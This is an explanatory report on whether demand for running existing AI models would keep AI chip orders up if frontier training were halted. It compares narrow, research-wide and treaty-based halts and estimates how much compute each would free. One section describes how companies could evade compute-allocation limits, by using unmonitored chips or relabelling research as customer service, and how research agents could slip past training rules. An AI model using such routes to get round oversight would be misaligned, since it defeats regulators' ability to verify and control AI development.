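# Would inference demand sustain AI chip orders if only frontier training stopped?

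## What accelerators do, who orders them, and the argument to be tested

Companies that build artificial intelligence use large fleets of specialised chips to train models and to run them. A halt on frontier training would forbid training the most capable models but could leave it legal to run existing ones. People would go on using those models every day. If suppliers ordered new chips to meet that demand, the chip industry would carry on much as before, but if they used the chips already installed, it would lose a large part of its business until the spare capacity ran out.

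### The chips and their two jobs

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, in enormous quantities. Designers give up some of the flexibility of an ordinary processor so that the chip can do thousands of these operations at once. The graphics card in a gaming computer works the same way, calculating the colours of millions of pixels in parallel. Nvidia, which made its name with such cards, still calls its data-center accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units). Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. AMD and the Chinese company Huawei sell others. These five designers account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI.

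A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a procedure for combining them with an input. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. An email provider trains a spam filter by running it on messages that people have already marked as junk or not junk, and adjusting the weights a little after each wrong guess. Developers begin training a chatbot in much the same way, but on a vastly larger scale, by having it guess the next word of a text.

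Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. An email filter sorting mail is performing inference, as is a chatbot answering a question. Scrolling through Instagram also triggers inference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the algorithms behind the feed as large transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots.

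The same accelerator can usually handle either training or inference. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses its computing capacity both for research and training and for serving around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If frontier training stopped, the chips used for it could serve users instead. This weakens the case that chip orders would stay brisk during a halt, because each reassigned chip is one fewer that needs to be bought.

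### How much capacity exists, and who owns it

A plain count of chips means little, since a new accelerator may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed here means operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format now common in both training and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

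The H100-equivalent is based on chip specifications, but a chip's usefulness also depends on the work it does. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over one year, while the capacity to run AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates how much more agent work the newer fleet can do.

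By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Not all were running, because buyers need weeks or months to install them. Epoch AI puts the operating total at about 16 million if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The stock has grown a good deal since. The capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI.

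Hyperscalers are the companies that own the largest data-center fleets: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Some writers leave Oracle out, so totals from different sources may not be comparable. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese firms, SpaceX's AI division and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave own part of the rest.

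A hyperscaler that owns accelerators can rent them to other companies, give them to its own AI laboratory, or use them in its products, for instance to choose advertisements or write the summaries above Google's search results. Oracle mainly rents its chips out, while Meta has no cloud business and uses its own. Epoch AI considers it quite unclear which of these uses is the largest for the group as a whole, so any forecast of how a halt to frontier training would affect orders is uncertain too.

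### From a user's payment to the next chip

Chatbot subscribers, and firms that pay for each piece of text a model processes, pay developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These two companies own little, if any, of the hardware they use, so they spend much of that money on renting it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Investors help cover such bills, so rent can exceed what users pay. Google and Meta receive money from advertisers and run their models on chips they own.

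The rent goes to cloud companies, chiefly hyperscalers, and they decide how many accelerators to order. They record this spending as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets, here data centers and the chips in them. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated from company accounts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for all of 2026 totaled $720 billion to $740 billion, excluding Oracle. Chang (2026) reported in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

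These sums are much larger than the chip orders they include, because capex also pays for land, buildings and power equipment, and in Amazon's case for warehouses. The companies do not publish the share that goes to accelerators. Epoch AI estimated that for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia, purchases from Nvidia had reached about 30% of capex in 2024. A fall in capex therefore need not mean an equal fall in chip orders, since a company could stop starting construction on new sites and still buy chips for the finished ones.

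Nvidia receives the largest share of spending on accelerators. Its five biggest cloud and hyperscale customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Many of the chips reach them through server manufacturers, so the direct buyer is often not the final owner. Google and Amazon also order accelerators of their own design. For its TPUs, Google pays Broadcom, a chip company that helps turn the design into a product.

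None of the main designers makes the whole chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces what happens next:

- TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), produces the logic, the part that calculates.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that holds the data and feeds it to the logic.
- TSMC then joins logic and memory into one package.

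Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $52 billion on accelerator components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before. Memory accounted for most of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that by the last quarter of 2025, memory made up 63% of component costs, packaging 15% and logic 13%. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay directly for new SK Hynix production lines, which suggests that investment in factories is closely tied to accelerator orders.

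The designer keeps a large share of the price. One Nvidia B200, a chip of the generation after the H100, costs about $6,400 to make and sells for a reported $30,000 to $40,000, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. At those prices, the margin is about 80%. Epoch AI notes that the manufacturing cost excludes the years of engineering behind the chip, so the margin has to cover that work and the engineering of the next chip. Nvidia reported a somewhat lower margin across all its products, 74.8% of revenue in the quarter to October 2026, and only part of that goes into research. The foundry and the memory makers likewise pay for their next manufacturing processes with earnings from their current ones.

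A chatbot subscription helps fund better chips through a chain of payments, but chip orders only loosely follow current use. Hyperscalers order chips months before they bring in any revenue, based on the use they expect. If they came to expect less growth, orders could fall while the number of users was still rising.

### What continued orders would mean for a halt

If a halt left the chip industry running, developers who resumed frontier training after a few years would find more and better accelerators in the world. People who want a halt to buy lasting time have reason to worry about that, though it should reassure those who fear that a halt would wreck the chip industry.

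Some rough arithmetic gives an idea of the size of the effect. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year were new. It also reports that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Suppose that buyers had spent the same amount as in 2025 in each of the next three years, with no growth at all, and that chips had kept improving at the old rate. Purchases would then have come to about 17, 23 and 29 million H100-equivalents, and the stock would have reached nearly 90 million, some four and a half times its starting level. Other assumptions give lower totals:

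| Yearly spending on chips, against 2025 | Yearly gain in capacity per dollar | Stock after three years (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 30% | 89 |
| The same | None | 60 |
| Half | 30% | 55 |
| None | Not applicable | 20 |

The sums ignore chips that wear out or that owners retire, and real spending in 2026 has already run far above the 2025 level. They are still good enough to separate two things that "sustained orders" could mean, which are that spending holds steady or that capacity keeps rising. Capacity can rise even if orders fall. Half the old spending would still have left almost three times the capacity after three years. But the 30% yearly gain comes from chip research, which a halved market might not fund at the old pace.

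A single developer would notice the difference when it resumed training. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with one million H100-equivalents could simultaneously run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that orders would continue through a halt on frontier training runs as follows.

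1. **Most AI compute is not frontier training.** The bulk of the world's accelerators do other work, which a halt would not touch. This fails if frontier training, together with the experiments and data generation that a strict halt would also stop, occupies a large part of world capacity.

2. **Use of that compute would keep growing with frontier models frozen.** People and firms would find more to do with the models they already had. This fails if past growth came mainly from new models that could do what the old ones could not, so that demand levels off soon after the releases stop.

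3. **That growth would need new chips, and buyers would pay for them.** Existing accelerators would fill up, and hyperscalers would have both the money and the motive to order more. This fails if the capacity that a halt sets free, along with more efficient software, can absorb several years of growth, or if the buyers' own customers and lenders pull back.

4. **Those orders would fund chip research that also serves training.** Designers would go on developing better accelerators, and developers could train on them once the halt ended. This fails if the remaining revenue is too small to pay for the research, or if the money moves to chips so specialised for inference that they are of little use for training.

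A weak version of the first premise already has fair support. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing capacity probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, even counting the inference they run for customers. The third premise is much harder to satisfy. Growth in use would have to exceed a sudden supply of spare accelerators, and hyperscalers would have to keep spending after losing one of their reasons to do so.

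The premises also depend on one another. The more capacity a halt frees, the faster use has to grow before anyone needs a new chip, so if the first premise is weak, the argument relies more on the second. The fourth can fail even if the others hold. The world would then still accumulate accelerators during the halt, but they would be little better for training than the ones it had at the start.

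## What a halt on frontier training would stop and what it would leave running

People who call for a halt on frontier training mean different things by it. The mildest version would cancel a few very large training runs at a handful of companies. A stricter one would end most of those companies' research, and the strictest would also let governments cap the number of AI chips that factories make. All three are training-only halts, meaning inference for customers would stay legal, but they would free very different numbers of accelerators, so a premise that holds under one can fail under another.

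### Three halts

R&D compute is all the computing a developer uses to make models, including experiments, data generation, failed runs and the final training run, which produces the released model. The final run takes a minority of the total, so a rule can stop it and leave most R&D computing running.

- **The narrow halt** stops only final training runs above some threshold of computation.
- **The research halt** stops all R&D compute at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
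- **The low-threshold halt** sets the limit on training so low that it also stops much of the training that other companies do.

### Stopping only the largest runs

Lawmakers usually set training thresholds in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order that is no longer in force required companies to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Neither rule bans training runs of any size, but a narrow halt would ban runs above a threshold of this kind.

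The closest real case is a voluntary delay at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, into January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which he gives better security and alignment as the main reasons.

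Anthropic's other research continued while its large training run was delayed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a forecasting model's estimate that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, and adds that this is probably a little low. A developer can keep testing ideas and improving its existing models while a large training run is on hold.

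A developer can use chips idled by the halt for research experiments, so a short, narrow halt would free few accelerators to serve customers. The effect of a long halt is harder to judge. Developers do much of their research to prepare for the next big run, and if the law banned that run for years, they would have less reason to fund it.

### Stopping the research too

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published the most detailed options for a research halt in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper dates from August, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development. Its simplest option is a temporary pause during which companies must spend all their compute on serving customers (external inference). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think the US government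 could impose a slowdown with almost no preparation, and they see this pause as a stopgap.

A milder option would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on external inference and about 25% on transparent safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. "Transparent" means the company publishes the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that misused the safety share to improve its models would therefore pay for all of that work but share the benefit with its competitors. Lifland and colleagues still expect some leakage, and their forecasts treat the safety share as worth another 5% of capabilities research. Safety research also runs on accelerators, so this option would not by itself leave any accelerators idle.

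A rule set in percentages could even encourage some chip orders. Suppose a developer already at the limit wanted five more accelerators for capabilities research. It would also have to add 70 that serve customers and 25 that do published safety research. If it had enough customers to use the 70, it would have a new reason to buy chips. Regulators could remove that incentive by tightening the percentages as models improve, and Lifland and colleagues recommend adjusting them in response to measured capabilities.

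Most developers would first have to move a large part of their existing chips to other work, though. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposed that companies publish audited accounts of their compute use and use no more than about 15% of their compute for capabilities research. In its example of a hypothetical company under a slightly looser limit, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. With a fleet of constant size, customers' use could grow 2.7-fold before the company needed another chip to serve them. The example shows why a research halt threatens chip orders much more than a halt on frontier training alone.

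### A low threshold, with rules for the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods, wants a much stricter regime. Its Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits:

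| Computation in the run | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Illegal |
| Between 10^22 FLOP and the limit that applies | Legal with written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, using only techniques on an official list |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Legal without approval |

The training runs that would stay legal are small. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, the top of the legal range, so the largest legal run takes 32 H100-years. One percent of the accelerators that designers had sold by the end of 2025 could complete more than 6,000 such runs in a year. Legal training and fine-tuning would therefore occupy few chips. But the ban would cover a good deal of ordinary model-making, since developers had already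 trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

The limit could also cover models other than chatbots, such as those that rank posts on Instagram or steer a car, because the draft counts any process that optimises an AI's weights as training. The treaty's technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considered safe. A limit on FLOP alone would let frontier developers apply to run thousands of small experiments, but the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

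Its rules for hardware matter more to chip orders than its training limits do:

- Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility.
- Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory to the data center. Factories that they could not monitor would have to stop making them.
- Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.
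- The United States and China could jointly cap yearly production, at a level that would "allow replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications".
- Governments would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips, and into better ways of making them.

If the two countries used the cap, orders would stay near replacement level even if user demand soared. The limits on chip research would make the fourth premise false, since inference revenue cannot pay for illegal research. Scher and colleagues considered harsher measures, such as a ban on all new AI chips. They decided against the ban because they want people to keep the benefits of existing models and think inspectors could monitor production well enough.

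### Slowing down without a halt

Much of the debate in late 2026 has been about "pacing", which usually means something milder than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He asks frontier developers to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. He also asks companies in democratic countries to agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and calls for coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

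The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), recommends legislation for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Lifland disagrees and wants the United States to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

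Amodei's speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a compute cap as a limit on how much computing goes into capabilities research, and a lag as a limit on which models may help with it. A lag would have little direct effect on chips, because a developer could comply by running an older model on the same ones.

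Proposals to move compute from research to inference would affect orders more. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) calls these input limits, as distinct from safety gates (standards that a company must meet before it goes further) and speed limits on progress itself. Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Leicht credits Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with generating excitement about the idea by suggesting that Meta might shift more of its compute from R&D to inference, and adds that cynics might note that Meta has a better record on products than on breakthroughs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a similar shift only if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. Policy would then steer compute and talent away from that research, for example towards inference and new applications.

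Leicht thinks companies could game input limits fairly easily, but still fears that politicians in a hurry would choose the bluntest ones, such as requiring all compute to go to external inference. Companies could cheat by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this threatens almost any limit on the resources for AI research, and that regulators therefore need a verified account of what the whole fleet is doing. Companies could also describe research as service to customers, which even an honest auditor could have trouble detecting.

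### Where training shades into inference

The longer version of the reallocation proposal (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have companies log every workload's type, user, model and hours of chip time. Someone would still have to decide the type, which is hard for several common kinds of work.

| Work | Narrow halt | Research halt | Low-threshold halt, as MIRI drafted it | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
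| Reinforcement learning | Stops it only in large final runs | Stops it at frontier developers | Stops it above 10^23 FLOP on older models | Many |
| Synthetic data | Leaves it legal | Stops in-house generation | Limits training on the data more than generation | Many |
| Distillation | Leaves it legal below the threshold | Stops it at frontier developers only | Allows small runs | Few |
| Fine-tuning below the threshold | Leaves it legal | Stops it at frontier developers only | Allows it, with approval above 10^22 FLOP | Few |
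| Research agents inside a developer | Leaves them legal | Stops them | Restricts their research, but not through the FLOP limits | Many |
| Longer reasoning for customers | Leaves it legal | Leaves it legal | Leaves it legal | Many |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which at the level of the chip is inference. A rule would miss most of this computing if it counted only the weight adjustments as training, and all of it if it counted only pretraining. The omission could be large, since xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4, according to Ord. MIRI's draft avoids this gap by naming reinforcement learning in its definition of training.

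Synthetic data is text that one model writes so that another can learn from it. OpenAI reportedly ran its model o1 many times to make training data for its successor, o3. Under a narrow halt, a developer could spend years generating such data and storing it until training resumed. This would keep accelerators busy, but it would also make the restart faster. A research halt forbids the practice, yet a developer could save the answers it produces for paying customers, or arrange for a friendly customer to ask useful questions. Dean and Larsen's sample accounts include a category for customer service whose outputs the company trains on. It makes up about 2% of the company's compute, and they seem to add it to capabilities research, which brings that total to 66%.

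Distillation trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. When another company does the training, the frontier developer only sells answers, which is external inference and legal under a research halt. Lifland and colleagues think much of China's progress already comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Distillation during a halt could hurt chipmakers, because it takes few accelerators and the small model then needs fewer of them for each answer than the larger one.

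Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular job, accounts for very little of the world's demand for AI chips. A fine-tuning run at MIRI's limit for older models would take about ten weeks on 16 H100s.

Research agents are a much bigger problem for anyone drafting a halt. When an agent writes code or plans an experiment, no weights change, so limits on training do not apply. Scher and colleagues admit that inspectors would find it much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than what an old one is working on. In 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment now looks outdated, since by September 2026 Amodei was attributing a drastic acceleration since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors.

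Scher and colleagues themselves argue that once models can automate a substantial part of AI development, governments will have to control inference as well as training. A treaty signed today might therefore restrict some of the inference that the 2025 draft would have left unrestricted, which weakens the case for sustained chip orders.

Longer reasoning looks more likely to sustain chip orders. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and on hard problems they tend to do better when they write more, which takes more computing. Ord points out that if tasks took 100 times as much inference, the same chips could run only 1% as many copies of a model at once. Ord also warns that longer reasoning could undermine training thresholds, since a developer could make a legal model more capable by running it for longer.

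In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested how far longer reasoning can substitute for more training computation. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to match the scores that models trained with ten times the computation reached with about 111,000. The difference is given in the post as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts imply about 14-fold. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising once models had used a certain number of tokens. Longer reasoning could therefore raise demand for chips during a halt, but customers would have no reason to pay for more of it once a model's scores stopped rising.

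### What decides the effect on orders

The exact FLOP threshold matters less to chipmakers than the attention it gets suggests. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^24 would outlaw many more models, but by MIRI's arithmetic even a 10^26 FLOP run takes only about 3,200 H100-years. Companies would have to do a very large number of such runs for the choice of threshold to noticeably affect world demand for accelerators.

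The effect on chip orders depends heavily on whether the rule covers R&D compute. If it stops only the largest training runs, frontier developers can keep most of their chips busy with research and have reason to keep ordering more. If it also stops the research, those chips become available to serve customers, and new orders depend on how quickly customer demand uses up that capacity. The rule would not cover the rest of the world's AI chips, which are probably the majority by Epoch AI's estimate, but the freed chips would compete with new ones for customers' work.

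The outcome also depends on whether the rule limits chips themselves. A cap on production would hold down orders however fast use grew, and a ban on better designs would limit buyers to more of the existing chips. In the earlier rough arithmetic, such a ban would leave the world's stock after three years about a third smaller than it would otherwise be, and a cap at replacement level would stop the stock from growing. The argument for sustained orders therefore holds only if the halt leaves chip production and chip research alone, and the research halt is the hardest case for it.

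### One country or many

A halt in the United States alone would still affect most of the relevant hardware, because the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). But the halt would probably be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland and colleagues estimated about a year, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from. Hyperscalers order chips months ahead and use them for several years, so if they expected research to resume within a year, they might keep most of their orders to avoid falling behind when it did.

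An international halt could last for years or decades, and buyers could not plan on a restart. It would also need much stronger checks, because neither side would trust the other to comply. Lifland and colleagues think that if governments had not prepared, each country might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a time. They also worry that developers who had accumulated accelerators during a long halt could advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed. In an earlier plan, the group proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with that danger. Governments that shared this worry would have a reason to limit chip production too, so a halt long enough to change buyers' plans would also be the most likely to restrict chip supply.

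## How much AI compute a halt would free

The argument for sustained chip orders assumes that frontier training uses only a minority of the world's AI compute. That depends on three fractions: the share of world AI compute that frontier developers use, the share of their compute that goes to R&D, and the share of that R&D compute that goes to final training runs. Multiplying the first two gives the share of world AI compute that a research halt would free. Multiplying all three gives the share that a narrow halt, which stops only the final runs, would free.

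Companies rarely publish these numbers, so researchers have pieced them together from electricity figures, leaked accounts and share prospectuses. By these estimates, the research halt would free about 22% of world compute and the narrow one 2% to 5%. The estimate for the narrow halt is fairly reliable, but the one for the research halt could be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

### What the five leading developers use

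In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity five leading frontier developers had at the end of 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference, on both rented chips and chips a parent company owns.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
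| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the world's operating total if buyers took one quarter to install new chips, and 51% if they took two. In May, Epoch AI concluded that the five together probably used less than half of world compute. It also said that cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add another 5%. The September figure for Anthropic already includes this use of its models. A share of 45% is therefore a reasonable and slightly cautious estimate to use in later calculations.

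OpenAI's figure is the most solid of the five because the company has disclosed how much power its data centers draw, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that power into a number of chips. Epoch first allows for the possibility that the gigawatts could include cooling as well as computers. It then assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales, and divides the power by what each model draws. The mix matters because a gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s, from the next generation, to do the work of about 1.2 million H100s.

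OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At going rental prices, that would pay for about 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is very close to the separate estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in the comparison, so Epoch AI widened the range of its estimate. One campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held around 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's, while its power, according to the memo, was about three quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips would explain some of that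 gap, and so would a fleet that grew mostly late in the year.

For Google and Meta, the difficulty is instead that outsiders know roughly how many chips each company owns but little about who inside the company uses them. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. It says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. Third parties estimate that in mid-2025 Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommenders. The company has since put much more emphasis on frontier AI.

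### Research and customers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for R&D in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for inference, so R&D took 74% of the combined amount. The estimates come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so the last quarter was a projection. OpenAI had reported $1 billion of research compute as one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion.

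By 2025 OpenAI split its compute spending roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. Anthropic still spent more on R&D that year. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put its training costs at $4.1 billion and its gross margin at 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. That margin implies that serving customers took about $2.7 billion of compute, which makes R&D 60% of the total.

These are shares of spending, which is a better measure of what a halt would free than the amount of arithmetic the chips performed. Spending is a poor guide to that amount, but it includes chips that sit idle between experiments, and a halt would free those too.

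Nobody has published a comparable split for the other three developers. Meta and SpaceXAI probably used more than half of their frontier compute for R&D, since neither sold nearly as much access to its models as OpenAI did. By the spring of 2026, SpaceXAI had enough spare compute that it agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

### Final training runs

Only a small part of R&D compute goes to final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

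| Company | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. To find the share that went to final runs, Denain and Wu estimated the computation behind each released model and converted it into money:

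cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. The estimate uses a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training, a lower one for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Uncertainty in either utilisation or price carries over directly to the result.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of OpenAI's training cost. Epoch AI estimated the model's cost from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) and the length of the training run (90 to 165 days). Mid-range values, such as 70,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, give about $400 million, out of roughly $500 million for all the models OpenAI released in the period.

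MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Excluding Hailuo's training runs lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes R&D spending on Hailuo. Denain and Wu also consider another explanation. A company behind the frontier can copy what worked for others and skip many of the experiments, so final runs should take up more of its budget. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

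Of the three cases, only OpenAI in 2024 involves a frontier developer, and that data is now old. Developers have since moved a lot of computing into reinforcement learning. Some of that is part of the final training run, so the final run's share may have risen.

### The multiplication

With frontier developers at 45% of world compute and half of that in R&D:

- **Research halt:** 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, or about 22% of world compute.
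- **Narrow halt, final runs at 10% of R&D:** 0.225 × 0.10 = about 2%.
- **Narrow halt, final runs at 12%:** 0.225 × 0.12 = about 3%.
- **Narrow halt, final runs at 23%:** 0.225 × 0.23 = about 5%.

Of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, the research halt would have freed about 3.6 million and the narrow halt between 0.4 and 0.8 million. Even if final runs took twice the share of R&D that Denain and Wu found, the narrow halt would free only about 4% to 10% of the world's AI compute.

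The true figure could be higher or lower than 22%. The 45% estimate of the developers' share is slightly high, but R&D could easily take more than half of their compute.

| Assumption | Developers' share of world compute | R&D share of that | Freed by a research halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D falls to a third | 45% | 33% | 15% |
| Median estimates, chips installed in one quarter | 38% | 50% | 19% |
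| Reference case | 45% | 50% | 22% |
| Median estimates, chips installed in two quarters | 51% | 50% | 26% |
| All developers like Anthropic in 2025 | 45% | 60% | 27% |
| All developers like OpenAI in 2024 | 45% | 74% | 33% |

The hypothetical company in Larsen and Dean's reallocation proposal uses only 19% of its compute to serve customers, a smaller share than any of these. If every frontier developer split its compute that way, a research halt could free as much as 36% of AI compute.

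A developer-by-developer calculation gives a similar result. It assumes that OpenAI uses half of its compute for R&D and Anthropic uses 60%. If the other three developers also used half, the research halt would free 20% of total operating compute. If they used all of their compute for R&D, it would free 30%.

The premise holds in all of these cases, because even in the worst one, almost two thirds of the world's AI compute would carry on as before. But the amount of compute a halt would free varies widely, and could be 15% of the total or as much as 36%.

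The estimates also leave out some frontier work. Epoch AI has not been able to estimate how much compute Amazon's and Microsoft's own model-building teams use, and a worldwide halt would cover the leading Chinese developers too.

### What has changed in 2026

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, does not show how much of its compute goes to R&D, because it reports compute and infrastructure as one line. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that line as $8.945 billion for the first half of the year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended filing, gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone. Sacra points out that the line includes spending beyond serving customers, so it cannot be used to calculate a profit margin on inference.

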